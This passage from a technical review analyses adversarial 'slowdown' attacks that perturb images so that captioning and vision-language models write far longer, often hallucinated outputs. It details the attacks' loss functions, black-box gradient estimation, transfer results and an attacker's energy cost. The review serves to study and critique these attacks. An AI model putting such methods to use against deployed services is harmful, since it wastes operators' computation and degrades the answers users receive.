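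For captions, though, the argument from variety is weak because it relies on a few extreme examples. MS COCO captions average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2, so by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 1.3% of them can be longer than 30 words. A 30-word cap would have cut the worst slowdown from nearly sixfold to about threefold, and the few captions it truncated would still have contained 30 words.

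An operator could measure how long the network's own captions are on ordinary photos and limit captions to a length just above that of nearly all of them, rather than leaving room for the longest training caption. A captioning app for blind users loses little if one caption in a thousand ends early.

The case for a high cap is stronger in translation, because users may submit whole paragraphs. The United Nations documents that Chen and colleagues examined don't justify the usual 500 to 600 tokens, but those documents were split into single sentences or fragments.

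The argument that decoders need a loose length cap because their outputs vary in length is strongest for vision-language models. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked a model to describe a photo of a parked vehicle in one sentence and then in detail, and the answers took 10 and 223 tokens. A cap of 30 tokens would have cut the second answer short, while a cap of 250 would let an attack make the first 25 times as long.

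In the same example, however, the request indicated how long the answer should be, which suggests that an operator could do better by setting the cap for each request. That is easy for an app with separate buttons for short and long descriptions. It is harder in open conversation, where software would have to estimate the right length from the user's wording and would sometimes get it wrong.

### Feeding the decoder its own tokens

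Chen and colleagues treat the feedback of earlier tokens as an obstacle for the attacker, so they added the dependency loss. But this feedback can also help the attacker once the earlier words have changed. The decoder receives human-written words as input during training but its own output in use. If the image makes it produce a few strange words, the next step starts from text unlike anything in the training captions. The end token may then stay improbable with little further influence from the image. Welleck and colleagues suspect that endless outputs arise partly because training never involves decoding, and they suggest training the network on sequences it has generated. The developers of Nougat reduced runaway output in a related way, by adding random errors to the training text.

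Nobody has measured how much the feedback contributed to the captioning attack. Chen and colleagues report no run without the dependency loss. The nearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who attacked the vision-language model BLIP-2 with three losses, separately and together. On MS COCO photos, the model's answers normally averaged 9 tokens. A loss that only lowered the end token's probability raised the average to 119. An "uncertainty" loss, which pushes all tokens towards equal probability at each step, raised it to 140, and all three losses together raised it to 227.

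The uncertainty loss both disturbs the words and suppresses the end token. If the end token has a probability of 0.91, making all tokens equally probable removes nearly all of it. The test therefore can't show which effect matters more, though the gain from combining losses suggests that the end token's own score isn't the only factor.

Removing the decoder's dependence on its earlier words would mainly make long captions faster to generate. An attacker might still make a non-autoregressive captioner's output longer or wrong, but the extra words would add little time.

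### An image signal that reaches every step

All four networks in the 2022 attack used attention, so their decoders drew on the encoded image at every step, and a perturbation could directly affect the end token's score even at step 50. In Show and Tell, the image enters only once, before the first word, so it can influence step 50 only through what remains in the hidden state after 49 updates.

This should make attention-based networks easier to slow down, but there is little evidence that it does. Every network in the 2022 experiments used attention. Aafaq and colleagues had earlier found Show, Attend and Tell only slightly easier to fool than Show and Tell, but their tests concerned wrong captions of normal length.

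There is also evidence that a continuing signal from the input isn't necessary. Show-and-Fool controlled whole sentences from Show and Tell, including where they ended, even though the image entered the decoder only once. In Welleck and colleagues' recurrent networks, the ten-token opening reached later steps only through the hidden state, yet some outputs still hadn't ended 1,500 tokens later. By then the opening can hardly have mattered, so the decoder's own recent text must have kept the end token from appearing.

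Supplying the image only once would therefore make an attack harder to control but probably wouldn't prevent it. It would also mean giving up attention over the image.

### Training only on short captions

The longest training caption in the 2022 experiments had 53 tokens, and most had around ten. Most of an attacked decoder's sixty steps are therefore at positions that very few training captions reached, and the last seven are at positions that none reached. Its end-token scores at these positions may be unreliable.

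Newman and colleagues studied outputs longer than those seen in training, and their results partly suggest the opposite. In one test, they used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network must convert into actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". They trained networks on outputs of up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right.

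| Decoder | Trained with an end token | Same network, end token blocked in the test | Trained without an end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| Transformer | 0 | 53 | 58 |

In the two right-hand columns, the researchers supplied the correct length. The transformer's jump from 0 to 53% means its main fault was stopping too early. Early stopping also hurt translation. Blocking the end token in LSTM translators trained on sentences of at most ten tokens raised their BLEU score on longer sentences from 1.75 to 4.64.

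Training on short outputs tends to make a network stop too soon, which hinders a slowdown attack. For example, a captioning network that has learned to stop after about ten words should be harder to keep going, at least near that length.

Past that point, however, the decoder may break down. When Newman and colleagues stopped the LSTM from ending its output, it tended to repeat the last action or write unrelated ones. This happened because, as soon as the end token became the most probable, the LSTM's hidden states stayed in one small region, which they call a length attractor, instead of moving between the regions associated with different actions. LSTMs trained without an end token had no length attractor and could continue the pattern of actions.

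If captioning networks have similar attractors, an attacker would do better to keep the decoder from reaching them than to suppress the end token at every step afterwards. This is a reason to change the earlier words, as the dependency loss does.

Longer training captions would cover some of the output lengths missing from the training data, but they would also require a higher limit on output length. They might not prevent runaway output either, since document models trained on whole pages still get stuck repeating text. Short training captions probably explain some of the nonsense in attacked captions better than they explain the length of those captions.

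### A tendency to repeat

A decoder stuck in a loop never reaches a natural stopping point. If it writes "of the Order of the Order of the", every new token is in the middle of a phrase, where the end token is unlikely. An attacker who starts such a loop may not need to do anything more.

Loops also strengthen themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it appears, for nearly all the phrases they tested, including random ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that one earlier occurrence of a sentence made its words more probable in over 90% of cases.

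Repetition depends heavily on the decoding method. Holtzman and colleagues had a larger version of GPT-2 write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted those that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened in 73.66% of passages with greedy decoding, 28.94% with a beam of 16, and 0.36% with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.95, compared with 0.28% for human text. Sampling reduces repetition because it sometimes picks a word that breaks the loop. It helps less if the threshold is low or if the loop is already so strong that the repeated word is the only one in the nucleus.

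These results come from open-ended writing, and captioning networks may loop less. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is a smaller problem in tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. The evidence for this explanation isn't strong because, according to *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022), comparisons between such tasks and story writing have always involved many other differences. Even if the explanation is right, the input's constraint on the output gives little protection against an adversarial image, which may no longer limit the decoder to sensible descriptions.

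Training data also affects looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that repetition in a model's training text correlates strongly with loops in its output. They greatly reduced the loops by making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. Ten-word captions leave little room for repeated phrases, which is another reason to expect fewer loops from captioning networks.

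Chen and colleagues report the attacked captions' lengths and BLEU scores, but not how many of the captions were loops. Either a loop or a string of unrelated words could produce a BLEU score near zero. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that an attack can work without loops. One of their losses rewards variety among the hidden states, which should discourage repetition, yet that loss alone lengthened BLIP-2's answers from 9 tokens to 104.

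A penalty on repeated words would therefore stop some attacks but not those that produce varied text. It might help a little against those too, because it lowers the score of every word already in the caption but does not lower the end token's score. A decoder can also repeat itself and still stop, as when one of Welleck and colleagues' self-terminating networks repeated "of the Order" and "of the Republic" many times before ending its sentence normally.

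### LSTM and plain recurrent decoders

In the 2022 results, LSTM decoders seem more vulnerable than plain recurrent ones. Under the L-infinity norm, decoder calls rose by 354% and 380% on the two networks that Chen and colleagues list with LSTMs, and by 271% and 115% on the two with plain recurrent decoders. A plausible explanation is that an LSTM's gates help it retain information over many steps, possibly including information from the adversarial image.

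But the four networks also had different encoders, and the perturbation on the ResNet network, which slowed down least, was only about half as large as on the others. The L2 results can't show which of these differences mattered, because nearly all captions reached the length cap with every decoder.

It is also uncertain which decoder each MS COCO network had. If the plot labels in the paper's appendix are right, the two LSTM networks slowed down by 354% and 115%, and the two plain recurrent networks by 271% and 380%. The plain recurrent networks would then have slowed down more on average, which reverses the apparent difference between the two types.

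Welleck and colleagues' better-controlled comparison favours the LSTM. With greedy decoding, 12.35% of the plain recurrent network's outputs never ended, against 1.53% of the LSTM's. With whole words as tokens, the figures were 6.07% and 1.03%. The plain network's rate had a standard deviation of about five percentage points between training runs in both cases. The plain networks also predicted text less well, so the difference may reflect general quality as much as the type of decoder. The inputs were ordinary ones, so the results may be a poor guide to how well either decoder resists an attack.

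Research on counting gives another reason to expect LSTMs to stop more reliably. Newman and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can count their steps efficiently, and that LSTM translators do something similar to track sentence length. A captioning network that counts could learn to stop after about ten words even if the sentence has gone wrong. But the count is part of the hidden state, so an attacker with access to the parameters could try to alter it.

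A fair test would attach each type of decoder to the same encoder, train several copies of each on the same captions, and attack them all under one strict limit on perturbation size. The maximum caption length would also need to be high enough that most attacked captions end before reaching it.

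## The captioning attack tried on vision-language models in 2024

Gao and colleagues were the first to run the NICGSlowDown losses on large vision-language models. They used them as a baseline for their own attack, verbose images, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. Their measurements show that the older attack can be applied to such models, with a large effect on some and a small effect on others, although they argue that it "cannot be directly applied" to them.

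### Four models, from captioner to chatbot

BLIP, the smallest of the four models, has 224 million parameters and is close to an ordinary transformer captioner. BLIP-2 joins an image encoder to OPT, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 are both instruction-tuned and use Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues gave BLIP and BLIP-2 only the image. They asked the other two, "What is the content of this image?"

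They drew 1,000 photos at random from MS COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Each attack ran for 1,000 rounds with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, almost the same as in 2022. They reused only the losses from NICGSlowDown and searched with PGD, which keeps the image within the budget, whereas the 2022 search often exceeded it. The models generated up to 512 tokens using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, and the reported lengths are averages over three runs.

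A second baseline came from sponge examples. The attacker changes the image to increase the activations, the intermediate values throughout the network. The objective includes neither the end token nor the output length.

The table shows the average output length in tokens on MS COCO, with the growth factor in brackets for the two attacks that target length.

| Model | Clean image | Sponge | NICGSlowDown losses | Verbose images |
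|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 65.8 | 179.4 (17.9×) | 318.7 (31.8×) |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 22.5 | 103.5 (11.7×) | 226.7 (25.7×) |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 92.7 | 93.7 (1.5×) | 140.4 (2.2×) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 220.3 | 232.8 (5.1×) | 321.4 (7.1×) |

Random noise within the same budget left the lengths almost unchanged. The ImageNet results followed the same pattern, and the old losses lengthened output by factors of 19.0, 16.0, 1.5 and 6.0.

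On BLIP and BLIP-2, the old losses did far better than the sponge attack, so targeting the end token clearly helped. On the two instruction-tuned models, they did hardly any better. InstructBLIP, for example, wrote 93.7 tokens with the old losses and 92.7 with the sponge attack. Since the sponge attack doesn't target the end token, much of the effect on these models may come from disturbing the image encoder in a structured way, which random noise doesn't do.

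The sponge attack also matched the old losses when BLIP-2 answered questions about photos instead of captioning them. Its answers, normally about 6 tokens long, grew to 133 tokens with the sponge attack, 128 with the old losses and 272 with verbose images. A second question-answering dataset gave similar results.

### Does sampling rule out the old losses?

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why earlier attacks can't be applied directly. The first is that those attacks were designed for text-only or smaller models, which is true but doesn't show that they fail on larger ones. The second, more specific reason concerns the dependency loss, which weakens each word the decoder currently chooses. Greedy decoding always produces the same caption for a given image, so the attack has a fixed set of words to weaken, but sampling can produce a different answer each time, and the words weakened in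 one round may not appear in the next.

Sampling should make the search noisier, but the loss still works. The 2022 attack already recomputed the chosen words in every round because the caption kept changing. Chen and colleagues also define the chosen token as the most probable one, which exists at every step even if the decoder draws another. The verbose-images attack is subject to the same noise, since its probabilities at each step depend on the tokens sampled before.

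An appendix in the same paper provides a partial test. It reports BLIP-2's output length on MS COCO with four decoding methods.

| Decoding method | Clean image | NICGSlowDown losses | Verbose images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.2 | 195.4 | 324.0 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 9.5 | 305.7 | 437.0 |
| Top-k sampling, 10 candidates | 8.2 | 208.0 | 293.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 8.8 | 103.5 | 226.7 |

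The results seem to support the argument only in part. The old losses were only about half as effective with nucleus sampling as with greedy decoding, but they did slightly better with top-k sampling than with greedy decoding. Top-k sampling is random too, so randomness alone can't explain the drop with nucleus sampling.

A more likely explanation is that the methods allow different tokens. An attack that weakens the leading words spreads the probability over many tokens, so nucleus sampling may have to include the end token to reach a total probability of 0.9. Top-k sampling with ten candidates excludes the end token whenever ten other tokens are more probable, and greedy decoding excludes it whenever one is.

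Beam search made the attack stronger, whereas Chen and colleagues found that wider beams weakened it slightly for translation. On ImageNet with beam search, the old losses produced 426 tokens and verbose images produced 470, a gap of only 10%. The new attack's advantage was largest with nucleus sampling, the default for the main results.

Gao and colleagues later softened their claim. In *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, they say only that there is "room for improvement" when earlier methods are applied to these models. The evidence supports that wording. Even so, a year later the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* described NICGSlowDown as likely to work on vision-language models but not yet thoroughly tested on them.

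### Three new losses

The verbose-images attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the average probability of the end token over the N steps of the output:

L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(EOS)

The second, the uncertainty loss, replaces the dependency loss:

L₂ = Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ U)

U is the uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally probable. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from U. This divergence equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the model's probabilities, so lowering the loss spreads the probability more evenly. Unlike the dependency loss, this loss doesn't target one chosen word at each step.

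The third is the token diversity loss. Each token the model writes has a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and stacking these lists as rows gives a matrix. If the decoder keeps repeating itself, many rows are similar and the matrix has a low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for all its rows. The attack tries to raise the rank. Rank is a whole number and hard to optimise directly, so Gao and colleagues use the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a smooth substitute:

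L₃ = −‖[g₁; g₂; …; g_N]‖∗

where gᵢ is the hidden state at step i. The nuclear norm also grows if the hidden states simply get larger, so a lower loss doesn't always mean more variety.

None of the three losses measures length directly. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025), which presents a later attack, criticises earlier work for using the end token's probability as a stand-in for length.

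The attack changes the weights of its losses during the search. It scales the end-token and diversity losses to the size of the uncertainty loss, then divides them by functions that grow slowly with the number of rounds. It also uses momentum, which averages each weight with its earlier values. By round 1,000, the end-token loss counts about 1/49 as much as the uncertainty loss, and the diversity loss counts between 1/5 and 1/4 as much.

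The program can't have used exactly the published settings. They make the divisor for the uncertainty loss zero, so the program presumably leaves that weight at 1, as the calculation above assumes. They also make the divisor for the end-token loss negative in the first seven rounds, which would briefly make the end token more probable, but this should matter little over a thousand rounds.

### What each loss adds

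Gao and colleagues tried every combination of the losses on BLIP-2. The last two rows of the table give the results without changing weights or momentum and the results with the old losses.

| Losses | MS COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| End token | 119 | 148 |
| Uncertainty | 140 | 161 |
| Diversity | 104 | 129 |
| End token and uncertainty | 178 | 218 |
| End token and diversity | 151 | 152 |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 | 206 |
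| All three | 227 | 251 |
| All three, without changing weights or momentum | 152 | 145 |
| NICGSlowDown losses | 104 | 130 |

The uncertainty loss contributes most to output length. Removing it from the full attack shortens the output by 76 tokens on MS COCO and 99 on ImageNet, compared with 50 and 44 for the end-token loss and 49 and 33 for the diversity loss. Without the end-token loss, the attack still reaches 177 tokens on MS COCO, though the uncertainty loss also suppresses the end token.

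The weighting matters about as much as any single loss. With fixed weights and no momentum, the three losses together produced 152 tokens on MS COCO. With changing weights and momentum, either pair that included the uncertainty loss produced more. On ImageNet, the three losses without these adjustments beat the old losses by only 12%.

This makes the comparison with NICGSlowDown less even than it looks. Gao and colleagues searched for good settings for their own attack, whose MS COCO results ranged from 132 to 227 tokens depending on the settings, but they report no search for NICGSlowDown's losses. They also describe those losses as minimising logits, which matches the equations in the 2022 paper but not the code quoted in the reproduction notes. If they implemented the published equations, the baseline may have the same flaws, including the tendency to raise the end token's score when it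 is already high.

### An average that hides a wide range

The paper's abstract says that verbose images increase output length 7.87 times on MS COCO and 8.56 times on ImageNet. Neither figure describes a typical model. To get the first, one adds up the four models' average lengths on attacked images and divides by the same sum for clean images:

(318.66 + 226.72 + 140.35 + 321.35) / (10.03 + 8.82 + 63.79 + 45.29) = 7.87

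InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 normally write longer answers, so they account for 85% of the clean total and largely determine the result. The separate growth factors range from 2.2 to 31.8, and their plain average is 16.7. The old losses achieve a factor of 4.8 when calculated in the same way as the headline figure.

Running times vary just as widely. Gu and colleagues report that they rose about twofold for InstructBLIP and 24-fold for BLIP. A verbose image raised BLIP's running time from 0.21 to 5.13 seconds and MiniGPT-4's from 10.4 to 67.1 seconds, so MiniGPT-4's grew by a smaller factor but by far more seconds. Across outputs of up to about 1,000 tokens, Gao and colleagues found that both time and energy rose roughly linearly with length, as the formula T = a + bN predicts.

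### Long answers, short answers and refusals

The average lengths also combine successes with failures. On all four models, verbose images tended to produce either long or short outputs, with fewer in between. Gao and colleagues read the short ones and found two kinds. BLIP and BLIP-2 often produced a normal-length caption, so the attack had failed. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 more often gave a response like "I am sorry, but I cannot describe the image."

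Such a refusal is much shorter than these models' usual answers, so the attack reduces the operator's computation. Captioning networks trained only on captions had not learned to give such replies. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused.

Tests with different length caps give an idea of how many outputs ran on. The table shows average lengths for BLIP-2 on MS COCO.

| Length cap | Clean image | NICGSlowDown losses | Verbose images |
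|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 35.9 | 61.6 |
| 256 | 8.2 | 60.7 | 109.1 |
| 512 | 8.8 | 103.5 | 226.7 |
| 1,024 | 8.2 | 194.0 | 417.7 |

Raising the cap from 512 to 1,024 allows each output 512 more tokens. With the old losses, the average length rose by 90 tokens, or 18% of the increase in the cap. For the two smaller increases, the shares were 19% and 17%. The simplest explanation is that a little under a fifth of the outputs reached the cap whatever it was, while most of the others ended early. For verbose images, the shares were 37%, 46% and 37%, so about two fifths reached the cap. These are estimates, since the attacked images may have differed from one cap to the next.

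The growth factor therefore depends heavily on the cap. With the old losses, it rises from 4.6 at a cap of 128 to 24 at a cap of 1,024. This makes it misleading to compare the 11.7-fold growth on BLIP-2 with the nearly sixfold growth on the best-known 2022 network, whose captions could not exceed 60 tokens.

A fairer comparison uses greedy decoding, as in 2022. If each of BLIP-2's outputs either ended at its normal length or reached the cap of 512 tokens, about 37% reached the cap. With a cap of 60, the average output would then have been about 27 tokens, just over three times the normal length. The 2022 networks' outputs grew to between 2.2 and 4.8 times their normal length under the L-infinity norm. On this rough estimate, the old losses worked about as well on BLIP-2 as on the networks Chen and colleagues designed them for.

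InstructBLIP behaved differently, with outputs that averaged 140 tokens under the new attack and had a standard deviation of 57. With so little spread, at most about 2% of the images could have made it reach 512 tokens every time. The attack mostly lengthened its descriptions without stopping them from ending. The reported standard deviations need some caution, though, because one value for MiniGPT-4 is 264 tokens around an average of 233, which is impossible if every output has between 0 and 512 tokens.

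### More invented objects

In one example, BLIP-2 captioned a clean photo as "A boy looking at a bird on a cliff". For the attacked version, it described a lake, then added a crocodile, a dog, a car and several relatives.

Gao and colleagues measured hallucination with CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the photo. Under the attack, it rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP, from 12% to 52% for BLIP-2, from 24% to 56% for InstructBLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4. An image-segmentation model supplied the list of objects in each photo, so some objects counted as hallucinated may be real ones that it missed. Those misses can't account for the increase, because the perturbations didn't remove anything from the scene.

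They suggest that the invented objects lead to longer answers. The longer answers could also lead to the invented objects, since a model that has described everything in the photo and still can't stop has little left to write about except things that aren't there. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the text also became more diffuse after the attack, but this doesn't show which causes which.

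Captions lengthened by delaying the end token can still be relevant. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes further training that makes BLIP-2 and PaliGemma, another vision-language model, less likely to stop early. Their captions became much longer, and the added text contained relevant details. That training changed only the model, whereas verbose images alter the picture and disturb the choice of every word.

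Caption quality was poor with the old losses too. On BLIP-2, BLEU-1, which measures the share of single words matching the human captions, was 0.012 for the old losses and 0.026 for verbose images. The old losses scored lower even though their outputs were less than half as long, so padding alone should have hurt them less. Gao and colleagues noticed that models with stronger language models wrote more fluent text under attack. A fluent but false description is harder for a user to recognise as the result of an attack than a jumble of words.

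### Transfer between models

Chen and colleagues had not tested whether attack images transfer between models. Gao and colleagues made verbose images for each of four models and gave them to the other three. The table shows the resulting caption lengths on MS COCO.

| Image made for | Tested on BLIP | Tested on BLIP-2 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 10.0 | 8.8 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
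| BLIP | 318.7 | 36.1 | 91.9 | 229.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.5 | 226.7 | 109.0 | 296.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.4 (doubtful) | 140.1 | 140.4 | 270.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.5 (doubtful) | 140.9 | 100.1 | 321.4 |

The two doubtful results, in which images made for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 appear to lengthen BLIP's captions five- or sixfold, are probably measurements of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 listed under the wrong heading. BLIP takes about 0.016 seconds per token when it writes long outputs. In the doubtful results, the times are 0.045 and 0.211 seconds per token, close to the 0.047 and 0.229 that InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 take on clean images. The caption lengths also nearly match those of the two models' captions for clean images. The ImageNet results have the same problem, and Gao and colleagues left the figures unchanged in the conference paper and the extended version.

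Without them, the only evidence of transfer to BLIP is that images made for BLIP-2 increased its output from 10.0 to 14.5 tokens. Transfer in the other direction was stronger, at 36.1 tokens, but far below the 226.7 tokens the attack achieved with full access to BLIP-2.

Images made for InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 transferred much better to BLIP-2, which generated about 140 tokens, more than the old losses achieved with full access. But all three models use the same pretrained image encoder, so a perturbation that changes the encoder's output in one model also changes the input to the language model in the other two. An attacker who knows which public encoder a system uses could exploit this. The result doesn't show that the images would work on a system with an unknown encoder.

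Images made for BLIP raised MiniGPT-4's output from 45 to 229 tokens, even though the two models have different encoders. The sponge attack produced nearly as many, 220. On InstructBLIP, images made for BLIP produced 91.9 tokens and the sponge attack 92.7. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both seem to produce longer output when an image is disturbed in any of several ways, so the increase may have little to do with a transferable effect on the end token.

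### The same losses on video

The extended version of the work adds three models that describe short videos. Gao and colleagues gave each model eight frames per video and reran the old losses as a baseline. In their own attack, they replaced the diversity loss with one that makes the frames' features differ more from each other, so that the model has trouble combining them into one scene. The table shows average output lengths on 500 videos from MSVD, a collection of short clips.

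| Model | Clean video | Sponge | NICGSlowDown losses | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-2 | 14.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 165.8 |
| Video-Vicuna | 77.2 | 225.9 | 230.6 | 263.0 |
| Video-LLaMA | 59.5 | 145.9 | 172.9 | 180.0 |

The old losses made the output two to three times as long. They came within 4% of the new attack on Video-LLaMA but were far behind it on VideoChat-2. The sponge attack again did nearly as well as the old losses on two of the three models, which adds to the doubt about how much of the old losses' effect comes from the end token.

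### Smaller perturbations and shorter searches

Verbose images can make captions much longer through changes that are very hard to see. When the attack was limited to 2 brightness steps instead of the budgeted 8, BLIP-2's captions still averaged 92 tokens, ten times the normal length. With 32 steps, they averaged 287.

The search also works with fewer than 1,000 rounds. Making one image for BLIP-2 with all 1,000 used 67,231 joules, and each submission of that image made the model use about 304 joules more than a clean one. An attacker would have to submit it about 221 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeded the energy used to make it. A search of 100 rounds used 6,594 joules, and although its images were less effective, they reached that point after about 55 submissions.

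Gao and colleagues suggest overloading a service by sending many copies of the same image at once. A service that recognises repeated images could reuse its first answer, unless it has to generate a new one for each request. Later researchers applied this test procedure to newer models, including those in *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which uses verbose images as its baseline.

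## Tests on newer and larger models, 2025 and 2026

The image attacks of 2022 and 2024 both needed the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial services. Two later attacks didn't need them. Other papers still relied on full access to study what makes a large model keep generating text.

### Estimating the gradient from outside

In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker can submit images and see the answer and the token probabilities. The team included Simin Chen, who led the 2022 captioning attack, and Kuofeng Gao, who led the work on verbose images.

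Their attack adds a random noise pattern to the image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the scores of the two answers. Each round averages five such comparisons to estimate the gradient:

gradient ≈ (1/5) Σⱼ μⱼ × [L(δ + ημⱼ) − L(δ − ημⱼ)] / 2η

Here μⱼ is a noise pattern, η sets its strength, and L is the score the attacker wants to raise. These comparisons take 5,000 queries over a 500-round search.

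The 2022 attack couldn't optimise caption length directly because length has no useful gradient. VLMInferSlow only compares scores, so its score can include length itself. Two smaller terms lower the end token's probability and spread probability more evenly over the 100 most probable tokens. The end-token term weights each step a tenth as much as the next, so about 90% of the weight falls on the step where the answer stops.

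With the published weights, neither of the two terms besides length can change the score by much more than half a token, so they mainly help the search when two images give answers of equal length. They are still useful. One model's captions grew 64% longer when the score used length alone, 94% longer when it also used the end-token term, and 128% longer with all three terms.

Wang and colleagues tested small versions of Flamingo, BLIP, GIT and Florence-2 with greedy decoding. The table shows the average percentage change in output length on MS COCO. The researchers made the transferred images for each model by running the NICGSlowDown attack on the other three.

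| Model | NICGSlowDown, full access | NICGSlowDown, transferred | Verbose images, full access | VLMInferSlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 48 | −4 | 122 | 128 |
| BLIP | 54 | −9 | 125 | 72 |
| GIT | 44 | 4 | 100 | 76 |
| Florence-2 | 43 | −3 | 20 | 52 |

The paper describes VLMInferSlow as comparable to the attacks with full access, but those attacks ran for only 50 rounds. In 2024, Gao and colleagues optimized the NICGSlowDown losses for 1,000 rounds on the same 224-million-parameter version of BLIP, and its output grew almost 18-fold. VLMInferSlow's perturbations on Flamingo were also about three times as large as NICGSlowDown's, with an average L2 norm of 10.1 compared with 3.4. The results show that an attacker can lengthen captions without gradients, but not that gradients are of little use.

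The transfer results fill a gap that Chen and colleagues left. Images made with the 2022 attack had almost no effect on a different model and did no better on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4, where the change ranged from −8% to 5%. This is some evidence that the attack transfers poorly, but the paper doesn't say how long the searches for these images ran, and images from a 50-round search may have been too weak to transfer.

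Some of these models also change their output length without any attack. JPEG compression lengthened BLIP's captions by 29% and GIT's by 21%. Random noise shortened GIT's captions by 18% on MS COCO and lengthened them by 43% on ImageNet. VLMInferSlow's effect on Flamingo is much larger than these changes, but its effects on BLIP and GIT are less impressive when compared with them.

The longer captions still ended. In one example, Flamingo described a red telephone box in six tokens, but for the attacked version of the photo it wrote a 39-token sentence about a street sign. BLEU fell by between 21% and 38%, compared with 69% to 100% in the 2022 experiments, so the captions probably kept much of the original description.

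The effect was similar on larger models, with output growing by 79% on LLaVA-1.5, 61% on Qwen2.5-VL and 47% on MiniGPT-4. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later reran VLMInferSlow in *Hidden Tail* and found that output roughly doubled on Qwen2.5-VL and grew by 50% on MiMo-VL and 40% on Gemma 3. In the same tests, verbose images made with full access to the model lengthened output 3.8 to 5.9 times.

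### Where an answer is likely to end

*LingoLoop Attack* again assumed full access to the model. To find out when models tend to stop, the researchers first had four models each describe 10,000 photos. They recorded the end token's probability after every token and grouped the results by the preceding token's part of speech. In all four models, the end token was much more probable after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs. One would expect this of models that write complete sentences, since a description can end after "grass." but hardly after "green".

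The attack uses these averages as weights. Its end-token loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(EOS)

where wᵢ is large if the token before step i belongs to a class that often precedes the end of an answer. The search therefore works hardest on the end token's probability after full stops and other punctuation.

The table shows how much each part of the attack contributed on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The tests used 100 photos from MS COCO, 300 rounds, greedy decoding and a cap of 1,024 tokens.

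| Attack | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Verbose images | 328 |
| End-token loss, equal weights | 844 |
| End-token loss, weighted by part of speech | 927 |
| Hidden-state loss alone | 562 |
| Weighted end-token loss and hidden-state loss | 964 |
| The same, with momentum | 1,024 |

The weights added about 10%. A larger gain was unlikely, because a loss based on probabilities already concentrates on the right steps. Its slope with respect to the end token's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the end token's probability, so the slope is close to zero wherever the end token is improbable. The weights therefore mostly repeat information already in the model's probabilities. They also transfer well, since weights measured on three other models gave 901 to 921 tokens.

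With equal weights, lowering the end token's probability was enough to make a 2025 model write more than twelve times its normal length, without trying to change the earlier words. In 2022, Chen and colleagues had argued that an attack also needs to break output dependency. That step would have been optional on this model, though their end-token loss used logits and might not have worked as well.

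Verbose images did surprisingly badly by comparison, since they also include an end-token loss. The likely reason is the schedule described in the previous section, which steadily reduces that loss's weight. By round 300, it counts only about 1/37 as much as the loss that makes all tokens equally probable. That balance suited BLIP-2, on which Gao and colleagues tuned it, but it may be wrong for Qwen2.5-VL.

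### Hidden states and loops

*LingoLoop Attack* also measured the decoder's hidden states on batches of 20 images, gradually replacing clean images with ones that cause loops. As the share of attacked images rose, the hidden states became smaller and varied less in size, while the answers became longer and more repetitive.

This experiment shows that looping answers go with small hidden states. It can't show which causes which, and mixing the images in batches adds little to a direct comparison of the two groups. The better evidence comes from the attack itself, which pushes the hidden states to be small:

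L = (λ/N) Σₖ r̄ₖ

Here r̄ₖ is the L2 norm of token k's hidden state, averaged over the model's layers, and λ sets the strength. This loss doesn't involve the end token, but used alone it raised the average output from 68 to 562 tokens. The output became shorter again when λ exceeded about 0.5.

Even so, long output may not depend on loops. The token diversity loss used in verbose images pushes hidden states in nearly the opposite direction from the loss that encourages loops, yet it also made BLIP-2's captions much longer. Both losses may work partly because they disturb the model, as the sponge attack did in the 2024 tests. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, also produced long answers with hardly any loops.

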